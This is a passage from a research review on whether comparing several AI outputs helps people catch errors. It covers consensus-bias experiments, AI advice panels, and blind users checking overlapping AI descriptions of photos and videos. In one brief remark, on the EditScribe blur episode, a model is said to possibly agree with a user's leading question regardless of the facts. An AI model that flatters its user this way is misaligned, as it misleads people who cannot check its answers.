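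In one set of experiments, American and French college students summarizing short news reports were more likely to mention the sources when the reports contained conflicting statements. They also used hedges and similar tactics to deal with the contradictions. Readers can also pay more attention to the source when a text contradicts their own beliefs, though less consistently. Undergraduates remembered more about the source of a text on mobile phones and health when it contradicted their belief that phones are dangerous, but not when it contradicted their belief that phones are safe.

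When a user compares two AI outputs, asking where each claim came from helps only if the sources differ in a useful way, such as when one model is much stronger than the other. If both outputs come from the same model, or from two models of similar quality, the user learns little by asking and needs an outside check.

This research also suggests that agreement, unlike conflict, gives readers no reason to think about sources. Yet users most need to know whether outputs are independent when those outputs agree.

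### Several reports that rest on one source

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people give less weight to agreeing sources that all rely on the same expert. In their first experiment, 240 people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four positive articles, each citing a different expert, and one negative article. A second group read the same five articles, except that all four positive ones cited the same expert. A third group read one positive and one negative article. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

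The second group was almost as confident as the first. If people counted only original sources, the second group would have been no more confident than the third, because both had one expert on each side. The table shows how far each group's average was above that of people who read one article on each side.

| Experiment | Four reports, four sources | Four reports, one source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
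| Student essays on a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| News articles, with readers asked to recall the sources first | +14 | +11 |
| News reports of a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

Most participants could pick out the experts they had read about, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. The student essays were meant to rule out another explanation, that the inference is partly reasonable because an economist whom four journalists all choose to quote may be especially good. Students have no special ability to judge an economic claim, and all the positive essays contained the same six facts, but people were still about as confident as if the sources had been independent.

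In a further experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked participants whether they would find several articles more believable if each cited its own source or if all cited the same one. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference, and 16% preferred a single source. Even those who chose separate sources went on to give similar ratings in both cases, 20 points above the baseline when the articles cited four sources and 14 points above it when they cited one. These two groups had only 79 people in total, so the 6-point gap could be a real difference that the experiment was too small to confirm.

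By contrast, people gave repetition little weight when all the reports of a bear went back to one student who claimed to have seen it. It is easier to see that four reports of one sighting are still one sighting than that four articles quoting one economist are still one analysis.

Later studies have also found some discounting in other settings, but not much. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with mock social media posts in which only 23% of participants consistently preferred independent sources. According to Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"*, an earlier study led by Connor Desai found that the illusion shrinks when people learn how the original sources used evidence to reach their conclusions.

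The effect of citing different experts also depends on the number of repetitions. In the 2025 experiments, participants first saw one post on each side of the debate about genetically modified crops. They then saw nine more posts on one side, in three batches of three. For one group, each of these posts cited a new expert, while for the other, all nine cited the same expert. Confidence rose by a similar amount in both groups after the first batch. It then kept rising for people who saw new experts but levelled off for those who saw the same one. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which most posts opposed the crops.

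### Why several outputs of one model pose the same problem

Asking one model the same question three times is much like reading three articles that quote the same expert. The wording differs, but the measurements of repeated sampling showed that the model tends to make the same mistakes each time. Few users ask more than two or three times, and Connor Desai and colleagues found that in this range repetition was about as persuasive as independent confirmation.

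Shared sources are harder to notice when users compare several models. Yousif and colleagues printed the shared expert's name in blue, like a link, in every article. Two models' answers don't show how much training text the models have in common, and the models carry different companies' names.

However, four articles that rely on the same source provide no more evidence than one, while a second model provides some, even when its errors overlap with the first model's. Its agreement therefore deserves some weight, but less than an independent source's. These experiments tested only whether people discount complete repetition, so they don't show whether people can give partial weight to sources that partly overlap.

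The bear experiment suggests that the type of question could matter. A blind user who gets two descriptions of one photo from the same app might treat them as one witness repeating a story. Someone who asks about economics or medicine may be more likely to treat each new answer as a new opinion. Both predictions are guesses, since the participants judged human sources.

### Second opinions on AI advice

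In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied what happens when people see a second opinion beside an AI's recommendation. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. They saw an AI model's answer for every review, and the model was right on 15 of them. Some participants also saw the answer of another person who had judged the same reviews without the AI's help.

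The first experiment had 428 participants in four groups. One group saw no second opinions. The other three saw opinions from people who had agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

- Overreliance fell in all three groups with second opinions. In the group with the highest agreement, people followed the AI's wrong answers about 12 percentage points less often.
- Underreliance rose in all three. In the same group, people rejected the AI's right answers about 6 points more often.

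The 12-point fall in overreliance is larger than the 6-point rise in underreliance, but it improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the reviews, so accuracy gains 0.25 × 12 = 3 points and loses 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 points. This small net loss is consistent with the experiment, which found no significant change in accuracy. If the shifts were the same for an AI that is right 90% of the time, the gain would be 1.2 points and the loss 5.4. Lu and colleagues also conclude that second opinions on every decision are more likely to do harm when the AI is more accurate.

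The underreliance was partly due to poor second opinions. The reported agreement rates imply that the high-agreement advisers were right on about 72% of the reviews, the middle group on 52% and the low-agreement group on 42%. The last two groups did little or no better than chance. A good second adviser would contradict fewer correct answers, so people using two strong AI models would probably show less underreliance than these experiments found.

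The 20 reviews were 280 to 300 words each, nearly 6,000 words in total, but the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds. Most participants also can't have read the reviews in full, then, and many must have decided largely from the two recommendations, as users do when they can't check the content. But these participants could have checked, and people with more at stake might have.

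People did not follow the AI more often when the second opinion agreed with it. When the AI was wrong, those who saw agreement followed it somewhat less than people who had no second opinion. Disagreement lowered reliance much further, whether the AI was right or wrong. People without a second opinion already followed the AI most of the time, which left little room for agreement to increase reliance, so the agreement result does not necessarily contradict the illusion of consensus.

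A second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the source of a second opinion matters. The researchers showed the same human judgments but told some participants that the judgments came from another AI model. The label made almost no difference. Underreliance rose in all four groups with second opinions. Overreliance fell in three of them, but did not fall significantly in the group that saw opinions from a supposed second AI that usually agreed with the first. That group is the closest match to comparing two AI models, and it had the worst combination of results, including lower accuracy.

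### Asking for a second opinion

In their third experiment, with 336 participants, Lu and colleagues put the second opinion behind a button to test whether people would use it better if they looked only when they had doubts. Compared with people who had no button, those who had one rejected the AI's right answers more often. They also accepted its wrong answers less often, but that difference was not statistically significant. Having the option was therefore no better than always seeing the opinion.

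Most participants never pressed the button, but 31 people in the high-agreement group and 44 in the low-agreement group did. The researchers paired each person who pressed it with someone who had no button but was similar in age, education and other characteristics.

| People who asked at least once | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinions that often agreed with the AI | Fell from 61% to 47% | No significant change |
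| Second opinions that rarely agreed with the AI | Fell significantly | Rose significantly |

The first row is the best evidence that asking for an opinion differs from being given one, because it shows the benefit without the drawback. This may be because people asked more often when the AI was wrong. In the high-agreement group, those who used the button pressed it for 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right, but that difference is small and could be chance.

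The result is also open to doubt. People who press a button for a second opinion may be more sceptical of AI to begin with, and pairing them by age and education doesn't remove that difference. With only 31 pairs, the study could easily miss a moderate rise in underreliance. Underreliance also rose in the high-agreement group as a whole, which is odd if asking for opinions didn't cause it. A stronger test would randomly assign people who want a second opinion to receive one or not.

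### Panels of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AIs. In the main study, 260 participants in Japan each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered first, then read each AI's prediction with a short explanation, then gave a final answer. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right on 70% of cases, and a language model wrote their explanations.

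With three AIs instead of one, average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% to 73.7% and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%, but accuracy on the reoffending task did not differ significantly. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

The number of AIs mattered less than whether they agreed. The table covers cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's or the majority's. The upper three rows show overreliance, measured as how often people abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice. The lower three show underreliance, measured as how often they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice.

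| | One AI | Three AIs, unanimous | Three AIs, two to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance: income | 51% | 79% | 40% |
| Overreliance: reoffending | 27% | 58% | 25% |
| Overreliance: dating | 44% | 68% | 35% |
| Underreliance: income | 41% | 10% | 54% |
| Underreliance: reoffending | 64% | 46% | 69% |
| Underreliance: dating | 58% | 41% | 63% |

Unanimous advice from several AIs persuaded people far more often than advice from a single AI, whether the advice was right or wrong. When one AI dissented, reliance fell to about the level for a single AI or slightly below. With five AIs, one dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer in the reoffending and dating tasks, but had no clear effect in the income task. When five AIs split three to two, people were no more accurate after the advice than before it.

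Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because the AIs were more accurate than the participants when they all agreed. The risk is that they can all be wrong. When this happened on the income task, participants who had first answered correctly gave up their answer about four times in five. They also became more certain on average, since confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after a two-to-one split.

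In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, whether the models agreed depended on the case and was not randomly assigned. Profiles on which three models agree are probably clearer than those on which they split, so some of the gap between the columns may come from the cases themselves. The participants' comments do suggest that agreement had an effect of its own. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", and another found the repeated opinions "pressuring".

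In a second study, the researchers gave the three AIs faces, names and a conversational tone. This changed neither accuracy nor reliance, so the persuasive effect doesn't seem to depend on how human the AIs appear.

### AI agents that agree with one another against the user

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people answered an easy visual question after everyone around them had given the same wrong answer. On average, they gave that wrong answer too in 37% of trials. Attempts to repeat this with robots have had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one experiment in which people did not conform significantly to a group of robots and another in which they did, and suggests that the quality of the interaction may explain the difference.

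In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents that all took the same side. Every group heard the same arguments, so only the number of agents differed. When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved 0.5 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.2 points away. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one did. The researchers suspect that the pressure from five agents made some people resist.

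Participants felt more pressure to agree with a larger group of agents, but they did not rate its arguments as more informative. Song and colleagues suggest that people saw the agents as one system repeating itself, which is how a careful user should see several outputs of one model. People still changed their minds, but because social issues have no agreed correct answers, the experiment can't show whether these changes were overreliance.

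The kind of question may explain why Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did treat agreement as evidence. Lee and Lee (2026) compared a factual statement with a question of values in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*. They had 127 people discuss both with three agents over four rounds. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed and two supported. In a third, the two supporters switched sides one after the other in the last two rounds.

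People changed their opinions on the factual statement fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and their confidence rose early. When the agents switched sides one by one, confidence rose later but ended higher than in the group with a single opponent. The differences were smaller and less consistent on the question of values.

All three agents ran on GPT-4o, so their matching answers came from a single model. Some participants seem to have suspected this. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often inferred coordination and kept their own views.

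Lee and Lee argue that a dissenting agent encourages people to think more carefully. Their design doesn't isolate that effect, because participants with one agent against them also had two on their side, so they had less reason to change their minds. They also didn't measure whether participants ended up closer to the truth. The result shows that unanimous agents are persuasive on factual matters, but it doesn't show how much of that persuasion was overreliance.

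### Single choices and long answers

Experiments on advice don't test whether people notice a contradiction, which Glenberg's students failed to do. When two advisers each answer "positive" or "negative", any disagreement is obvious. Tsuchiya and Baba also made participants pick out the features that each AI had relied on, to ensure that they read every explanation. The results of these experiments therefore describe people who already know whether the advisers agree. A user comparing two pages of AI-written text has to work that out first, and may wrongly conclude that they agree.

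When advisers only choose between two labels, they also can't omit information. Neither can leave out a drowsiness warning, or mention one that the other doesn't. These experiments can't show whether people notice information that appears in only one output, or wrongly dismiss it for that reason. They also contain no cases where every output omits the same information.

The participants could not look anything up either. They could only choose between the answers in front of them, so a conflict could lower their trust without giving them a way to find out which answer was right. In daily use, the main benefit of a conflict may be that it prompts someone to ask a pharmacist or check a manual, so these experiments probably understate how useful second opinions are to people who can check.

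Tsuchiya and Baba's participants formed their own answer before seeing any advice, an advantage many users lack. A blind person who photographs an unfamiliar bottle, for example, has no initial answer. If people who start with the right answer abandon it this often when a panel unanimously disagrees, someone with no answer of their own is unlikely to reject the panel's answer.

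## Observed sessions: blind users comparing overlapping descriptions

Unlike the participants in the advice experiments, people using AI in daily life can ask a follow-up question, take another photo or listen for a clue. Several research teams have watched blind and low-vision people do this with prototype tools, often asking them to think aloud. The sessions show how conflicting descriptions lead people to check. But each study had only 10 to 14 participants, and most of the evidence comes from individual episodes, so it is hard to tell how common this behavior is.

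### Four reports on one edited photo

*EditScribe* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a photo editor for people who can't see the photo. The user types a request, such as removing a cat, and the software makes the edit and returns four overlapping reports. GPT-4V, an early multimodal model from OpenAI, writes each report from different material.

| Report | What the model works from | What the user gets |
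|---|---|---|
| Summary of changes | The photos before and after the edit | The main differences |
| AI judgement | Both photos, the request, and the old and new descriptions | A verdict on whether the edit worked, with reasons |
| New general description | The edited photo | A description of the whole picture |
| New object descriptions | The edited photo, with each object outlined and numbered | Details of each object |

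The designers wanted users to catch the model's mistakes by comparing the four reports. But the same model writes all of them, so the same error can appear in more than one. The judgement is the least independent, because the model reads the new descriptions before writing it and may repeat their errors.

Ten people used EditScribe in remote sessions of about two hours. Eight were totally blind, one could perceive light and one had low vision. In one part of the session, each person made five edits and rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that each edit had worked.

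| Edit | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| Adding text to the image | 6.4 |
| Changing the color of a wall | 6.2 |
| Removing a bowl | 5.8 |
| Blurring a person | 5.6 |
| Making a dog brighter | 5.3 |

Everyone completed all five edits, so some of the lower ratings probably reflect doubts about edits that had worked. Chang and colleagues found that the reports on the first two edits were generally consistent, while those on the other three were sometimes confusing. For example, one participant gave the blur a 2 because he had expected it to cover the whole body and the feedback mentioned only the face. With ten people, the small gaps between neighboring ratings could be due to chance.

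### A person removed, or only blurred

One participant, a data analyst who used AI tools every day, often compared the summary with the judgement. After an edit meant to blur a woman, the summary described her as gone, but according to the judgement she could no longer be clearly identified, which implied that she was still there but blurred. The participant noticed the difference and asked whether there was a blurred human in the background. The system answered yes, and the participant concluded that the summary was wrong and the judgement was right.

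This episode contains all four steps of catching an error: a conflict, someone who notices it, a check and a result. The check is the weakest step. GPT-4V wrote both conflicting reports and then answered the follow-up question, so the participant had no outside evidence. Her question also suggested the answer, and a model that tends to agree with its user might have said yes either way. Asking "Is anyone in the background?" would have been a fairer test. She was probably still right, because EditScribe blurs people with an ordinary image filter that doesn't remove them.

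Another participant, a photographer, compared the same two reports and said he was more likely to ask a follow-up question when they were inconsistent. Cross-checking relies on users investigating such conflicts, although the evidence here is one person's account of his own habits.

### Agreement and test questions

The data analyst also relied on agreement. After she removed a bowl, the summary and the judgement both confirmed the removal. The bowl's entry in the object list was blank, and the general description no longer mentioned it. She thought the edit was correct because she had "multiple avenues of confirmation".

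Her evidence was better than one report repeated four times, because the model wrote the general description from the new photo alone and could have mentioned a bowl that was still there. But general descriptions leave out many objects, so the bowl's absence from the description was weaker evidence than an explicit statement that it was gone. She later said that EditScribe had more levels of checking than most people need, and that a short description of the change would be enough.

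Another participant wasn't sure that EditScribe was reliable and at first gave a 4 for his confidence that the bowl had been removed. He then asked separately whether the picture contained a bowl, a dog and a man. The first question was about the edit. He already knew the answers to the other two and asked them to test the system. EditScribe answered no, yes and no, as he expected, and he said he could have given a higher rating.

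Questions with known answers give a blind user a small sample of the system's accuracy, which comparing reports can't. His two test questions would also have exposed a system that always says yes or always says no. But two questions are a weak test, because a system that gets 30% of such questions wrong would still pass about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). A dog in plain view is also easier to recognize than the remains of a badly erased bowl.

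Most participants wanted another check before publishing an edited photo. Many would ask a sighted person or try a different image-description app, and some would run text-recognition software on any text they had added. One would print the image in raised dots on a Braille embosser. These checks are more independent than asking EditScribe another question. In an urgent case, such as a flyer for a lost cat, some would have posted the photo without another check.

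### Different wording mistaken for a change

Some conflicts that participants noticed were only differences in wording. When they brightened a white dog, the new object description sometimes described it as "cream-colored". The summary and the judgement both confirmed that the dog was brighter, but one participant wasn't sure whether cream is brighter than white. Another couldn't tell whether brightening a white dog naturally turns it cream. Someone who has never seen these colors may have no way to know that both words can fit the same dog.

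The participant who was unsure about cream later tried twice to change a cat's bow tie from red to blue. The object description went from a red bow tie with a bell, to a blue one with a button or ornament, to a blue one with polka dots. He thought the system might have added the dots, or that they might have been there all along without being described. The model may also have described dots that weren't there. He couldn't tell from the descriptions which was true.

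Other participants had similar trouble. The photographer heard one container described as teal and later as greenish gray. Another person edited an object and was told the visual difference was "indiscernible", but the object's description changed from dark to gray.

These false leads occur because EditScribe's model describes the edited photo without access to its earlier description. A difference between the two descriptions can therefore come from the edit, from chance variation in wording, or from both. A user could gauge the chance variation by asking for two descriptions of the photo before editing it.

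Chang and colleagues suggest giving the model its earlier wording to reuse, or making its choice of words less random. Either should reduce false leads. But a model that reuses its earlier wording may also repeat earlier mistakes, so users would see fewer real conflicts too.

Wording did not explain every surprising detail. After one participant brightened a towel in a photo of a bathroom sink, the feedback described a newly added object that resembled a penguin. A penguin by a sink is easier to doubt than polka dots on a bow tie, which are plausible.

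### Checking a description against a video's sound

EditScribe's users had little to compare except text from the same model. Ning, Wimer and colleagues (2024) tested SPICA, a video player, with 14 blind and low-vision people, who could also hear the video's own sound. The videos came with audio descriptions (spoken accounts of what is on screen) written by sighted volunteers. SPICA adds AI descriptions of further frames (single images from the video). Users can pause and explore the objects in a frame, each with its own description.

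One participant got a description that mentioned two people but heard only one voice. He moved to the neighboring frames, whose descriptions mentioned only one person, and decided the first description was wrong.

Hearing one voice doesn't prove that only one person is present, because another may be silent, but the mismatch gave him a reason to look further. The neighboring frames were a better check than a second description of the same frame, since each gave the AI a new picture. The check was still imperfect because the same captioning model described frames that had no human description, and a quick cut can bring someone into view for a single frame.

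A second participant came across an accordion while exploring the objects in a kitchen. She decided that it was probably something else, perhaps a cutting board or a washcloth, because accordions are rare in kitchens. The same reasoning would lead a user to reject a real accordion in a video about a musician practicing at home. It also wouldn't catch a description of a kettle that isn't there, because kettles are common in kitchens.

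Sounds in the video often prompted participants to look more closely, and about 15% of the frames in which they explored objects came right after a new sound. SPICA also adds sounds of its own. When a user selects an object, the software plays a recording that matches the object's description, such as a honk for a parked car. Ning and colleagues found that this didn't confuse participants once they knew how it worked, although some disliked effects that didn't fit the object. The added sounds can't confirm a description, because the software chooses them based on that description, so a user might hear an accordion that the AI had invented.

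### Claims with nothing to compare

SPICA's users couldn't handle an error properly when they had nothing to compare it with. This happened when the AI listed an object that was missing from the frame's description and made no sound in the video, or when scenes changed quickly and there was no human audio description. Participants usually skipped these parts. One said he ignored the AI's information and relied on the original sound and audio descriptions.

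An object that appears in only one layer and makes no sound is a unique mention. In a test on 20 videos, 94% of SPICA's object labels were correct. Accuracy may be lower for objects that nothing else confirms, but a user who ignored all of them would probably discard far more correct labels than wrong ones. The object layer also adds what the frame description leaves out, so its most useful information is often the hardest to check.

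SPICA also removes some conflicts before the user can notice them, because GPT-4 rewrites each object description to fit the frame description. One frame description had Rachel appearing behind Ross in his doorway, and an object description had a blond woman in a black and white dress. GPT-4 rewrote the object description to call the woman Rachel. Such rewriting makes the descriptions easier to follow and can correct mistakes. But if the frame description had named the wrong woman, the rewritten object description could have repeated the error, leaving the user no conflict to notice.

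Users can't compare layers that they don't open, and participants explored the objects in only 39% of the frames where the video paused. One participant did so in 92% of those frames, while the person who rejected the accordion did so in 13%. Some skipped the objects when the frame description was detailed. Another skipped them when it was short, because he assumed that there wasn't much in the scene, but a short description can also mean that the AI left a lot out. Even the object layer missed about a fifth of the objects that human annotators had marked in the test.

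### Follow-up questions that misled users

In *GenAssist* (Huh, Peng and Pavel, 2023), 12 blind and low-vision creators chose among four AI-generated images using two interfaces. The simpler one gave a short caption and a list of objects for each image and let people type questions. The other, also called GenAssist, added summaries of how the images differed and tables of answers to ready-made questions.

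In a test on 80 images, the software listed about 15 objects per image, of which two or three were wrong. People using the simpler interface often asked about objects that seemed out of place, but the answers didn't always help. One participant asked where the television was in an image that had none. The system correctly answered that there was no television, but the object list included one, and the participant was so unsure that they stopped considering the image.

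Another participant asked where the lollipop was in a picture of George Washington shaking hands with Abraham Lincoln. There was no lollipop, but the system answered that it was in the man's mouth. The participant had picked out a false claim to check, but the answer made the claim look true. "Is there a lollipop?" would have been a better question, because asking where an object is assumes that it exists. The model that answered, BLIP-2, was also much weaker than current models.

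GenAssist included the same object lists, but its users avoided this problem. Huh and colleagues explain that users either paid more attention to other information or recognized the errors by comparing several sources. Only the second explanation involves detecting errors. When judging ready-made images, all 12 participants asked follow-up questions with the simpler interface, while only one did with GenAssist. The extra information saved them effort, but it also meant that they rarely tested a claim themselves.

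In the GenAssist study, three people did notice conflicts between descriptions. The summary of one image described an old woman as walking, but the answer to "Is she dancing?" was yes. One participant reasoned that dancing is hard to capture in a single image, so the woman was probably dancing and only looked as if she were walking. This explanation is reasonable, but the participant accepted it without checking. The question came from the image's prompt, which asked for an old lady dancing, so the yes may partly reflect the question's wording.

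Users didn't notice errors that nothing contradicted. One participant wanted an image of a stressed woman. GenAssist described the woman in one candidate as happy, although her expression was neutral. The participant, who had no reason to question the description, rejected the image and may have lost a usable picture.

### Noticing what is missing

Users can sometimes infer a missing fact from the rest of a description. In *ADCanvas*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) watched 12 blind and low-vision video creators write audio descriptions with an AI agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5. The agent drafted and edited the scripts and answered questions about the videos.

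One participant was reviewing an AI-written script for a video about a mug cake. The script jumped to a finished cake, so he asked how it was baked. The agent said it was done in a microwave. The script didn't mention a microwave, so he asked whether one appeared in the video. None did, but the cooking instructions appeared as on-screen text. He had the agent add them to the script.

He found the omission because he knew that cakes need baking, and this gave him a specific question to ask. A warning missing from a description of a medicine label is harder to notice because a name and a strength already sound like a complete label.

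Another participant asked twice for a description of the same scene "in as much detail as possible." The second answer repeated the man's curly hair, stubble, white T-shirt and sorrowful grimace, and added a furrowed brow. A participant with low vision preferred to write a line herself and then check whether the AI's description included anything she had missed. Her own draft was more independent of the AI's description than a second AI answer would have been.

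Li and colleagues observed that participants took extra detail in an answer as a sign that a line in the script was right. Detail is poor evidence of accuracy, because a model can invent it. However, the researchers found false information in only 4 of the agent's 68 answers to visual questions, although they didn't count omissions. Of its other 134 responses, 18 didn't match the request. Most often the agent did more than the user had asked, for example by editing the script in response to a question, so asking about a line to check it could change the line.

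Users can also notice an omission when they already know what is in the picture. Some EditScribe participants edited their own photos and wanted to change things that the software hadn't recognized as separate objects, including the text on a T-shirt and a partly hidden watch. In another task, the researchers mentioned that a bathroom photo contained medication bottles. A participant asked EditScribe to remove the pill bottle, but the edit failed because none of the object descriptions identified one. Without the hint, she might not have known it was there.

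*Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can find missing information by asking for it, even when the answers are accurate. Researchers played an AI assistant and read prepared descriptions of 3D computer models to 10 blind and low-vision people. The participants asked questions, rebuilt each model in clay and then asked for one change to its design.

The descriptions were good enough for a general impression but not for specifying a change. To edit a model, participants needed to know about features they hadn't known to ask about. Only two participants had any 3D modeling experience, which may have made the task harder. But better accuracy alone won't remove this limit of follow-up questions, because people can't ask about a feature they don't suspect is there.

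### How many errors users caught

Most of these studies collected episodes and ratings, but Hong and Kacorri measured how many errors people caught. Their 12 participants photographed 15 grocery items at home, one at a time, and then repeated the task. The app labeled each item, and participants said whether the label was correct and how certain they were. When the app's confidence was too low to give a label, it returned "Don't know" and they took another photo.

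The app was right 76% of the time. On average, each participant identified 49% of its errors and rejected fewer than one correct label in 30 trials. This made the labels they accepted more reliable, but about 14% were still wrong.

Participants' certainty was a poor guide to whether a label was correct. They were certain or very certain in 90% of the cases where they accepted a correct label, and in 84% of those where they accepted a wrong one. Eight of the 12 said that identifying errors wasn't difficult.

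Some errors were easy to find by touch. One participant could tell diced tomatoes from chicken broth because the broth felt more liquid. Touch doesn't help with products that come in similar cans, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, but a second label sometimes helped. One participant had two cans of flavored water, one apricot and one mango, and the app labeled both as apricot. She knew she had one can of each flavor, so when she reached the second can, and only then, she realized that one label had to be wrong.

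In the second round, participants had a new label for each item to compare with the first. They caught 46% of the errors, not significantly different from 51% in the first round. They were also certain less often, whether the label was right or wrong. One explained that the app had given her different information the second time, so she became unsure about trusting it, but the difference didn't show her which label was right. Participants also had to remember the earlier labels, and they decided faster, in 4.2 seconds on average compared with 6.8 in the first round. Users might do better if they could hear both labels together.

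### Whether more outputs helped

None of these studies tested whether people catch more errors with several AI outputs than with one. Everyone who used EditScribe got all four reports. SPICA's participants also watched videos with only the human audio descriptions, but the study compared their ratings of understanding and immersion, not the errors they caught. Even GenAssist's simpler interface gave people overlapping information through a caption, an object list and answers to their questions. Hong and Kacorri's second round came closest, but no comparison group repeated the task without new labels.

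Earlier research with a tool called ImageExplorer is more direct, although it measured scepticism. Kim and colleagues report in their 3D-modeling study that blind people became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored an image by touch, through several layers of description, than when they read AI-generated captions. But more scepticism, like lower trust, isn't always an improvement. To test whether it helps, researchers would need to give people one description of some images and several of others, with known errors in both, and count the false claims they accept and the true ones they reject.

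## Controlled experiments with readers of AI-written text

The studies of blind users left open whether extra outputs help people catch errors. Controlled experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to read one answer or several. Researchers have also run experiments on what readers do when a single answer contradicts itself or leaves something out.

### One, two or three passages about Nobel laureates

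Lee, Son and colleagues found five kinds of difference between ChatGPT's repeated answers and used two of them, a different main answer and a paraphrase, in the reading experiment in *One vs. Many* (2024). They asked 252 people in the United States and the United Kingdom which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. In a pilot, only about 20% of people could answer this without help. Each participant gave an answer, rated their confidence in it, and then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant called Infomigo.

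The correct passages named the United Kingdom and the incorrect ones named Germany. The researchers obtained one of each from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in September 2023, and edited them to make matching points about universities and research institutions. They then paraphrased each one twice to make three passages per country. There were 14 combinations of passages, counting different orders separately, and 18 people read each combination. Of these readers, 36 read one passage, 72 read two and 144 read three.

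Participants then answered three comprehension questions:

- The main answer: which country has the most laureates.
- A linked detail: a supporting point that was similar in all the passages but fitted the country that each one named.
- A common detail: a supporting point that was the same in every passage, apart from the wording.

The comprehension score was the share of these questions that a participant got right. It measured more than reading skill, because the right answer to the main question was always the United Kingdom. Someone who read only passages about Germany, understood them and believed them would still get that question wrong.

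Finally, participants rated the AI's capacity from 1 to 7, which is close to what this reference calls perceived reliability.

### How conflict affected ratings and comprehension

Lee and colleagues found that people who read conflicting passages rated the AI lower. In a regression that held other factors constant, conflict lowered perceived capacity by 0.16 standard deviations and raised comprehension by 0.13. Both effects are small compared with the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between people.

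The comprehension gain came from the parts of the text that differed. Conflict raised scores by 0.24 on the main answer and 0.15 on the linked detail, but had no significant effect on the common detail. One participant wrote that "the differences forced me to stop and consider the information". Others picked the passage that seemed more logical, more fluent or closer to what they already believed. Fluency is a poor guide because language models write false answers as fluently as true ones.

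Conflict raised comprehension by 0.11 with two passages but had no significant effect with three. Perceived capacity fell in both cases, by 0.18 with two passages and 0.13 with three.

The comprehension gain is harder to interpret than the fall in ratings. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted, and a gain appeared only after the regression adjusted for other factors, including the share of passages that were correct. But that share also determined whether a pair conflicted, because passages conflicted when exactly one was correct and agreed when both or neither were. Readers of conflicting pairs may have done well because the conflict made them think, or because one of their passages contained the right answer.

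Sets of three allow a fairer comparison, because two correct passages and one incorrect one have the same majority answer as three correct ones. The researchers found no significant gain with these sets. The experiment is therefore good evidence that conflicting passages make people think less of an AI, but weaker evidence that they help people understand the answer.

### Who switched to the AI's answer

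Lee and colleagues also measured how often participants whose first answer differed from the AI's ended up giving the AI's answer. They call this the switch fraction. When three passages conflicted, they treated the majority answer as the AI's. They left out conflicting pairs, which have no majority.

| Passages | Began right, switched to the AI's wrong answer | Began wrong, switched to the AI's right answer |
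|---|---|---|
| One | 3 of 3 | 11 of 12 |
| Two that agreed | 7 of 7 | 14 of 14 |
| Three that agreed | 8 of 9 | 11 of 12 |
| Three that split two to one | 11 of 16 | 27 of 38 |

When readers saw no conflicting passages, almost everyone followed the AI. They had no other way to check, and of the 19 people who knew the right answer and then saw only incorrect passages, 18 gave it up. Because one passage persuaded nearly everyone, the experiment had little room to show whether several agreeing passages are more persuasive than one. Tsuchiya and Baba did find that effect with panels of AI advisers.

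When the passages conflicted and most were wrong, 11 of 16 people (69%) switched to the wrong answer, compared with 95% when the passages agreed. But conflict also made people less likely to accept a correct majority, by almost as much. Of those who began with a wrong answer, 36 of 38 (95%) switched to the right one when every passage was correct, compared with 27 of 38 (71%) when one passage disagreed.

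The evidence for the harmful effect is stronger because more people began with a wrong answer. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 36 of 38 and 27 of 38 about 1% of the time, compared with about 7% for the gap between 18 of 19 and 11 of 16. In this experiment, conflict seems to have made people less likely to change either right or wrong answers, and did not make them better at telling the two apart.

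### Readers who followed the majority

Lee and colleagues expected a third passage to help, since it raises the chance that at least one is correct. It didn't help, and they suggest this was because most readers chose the answer that most passages gave and ignored a correct passage when it was outnumbered. One person who had read two passages that answered Germany and one that answered the United Kingdom wrote, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

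This reader took a conflict that should have prompted doubt as a reason for confidence. The two passages for Germany were paraphrases of each other, so the second added no evidence. The same would often be true of three answers from one model. A reader with only two outputs has no majority to follow and must decide another way.

Participants did worse on the main question when the first passage they read was incorrect, so order mattered too. Lee and colleagues also suspect that three passages were too much to read closely, so people skimmed and missed details. They didn't measure how carefully anyone read, so following the majority and skimming are both plausible explanations.

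### Estimates for more accurate models

Real models don't produce correct and incorrect passages in equal numbers. To estimate how the results would change with a model's accuracy, Lee and colleagues repeatedly resampled their participants so that the mix of passages matched models that were right 50% to 98% of the time.

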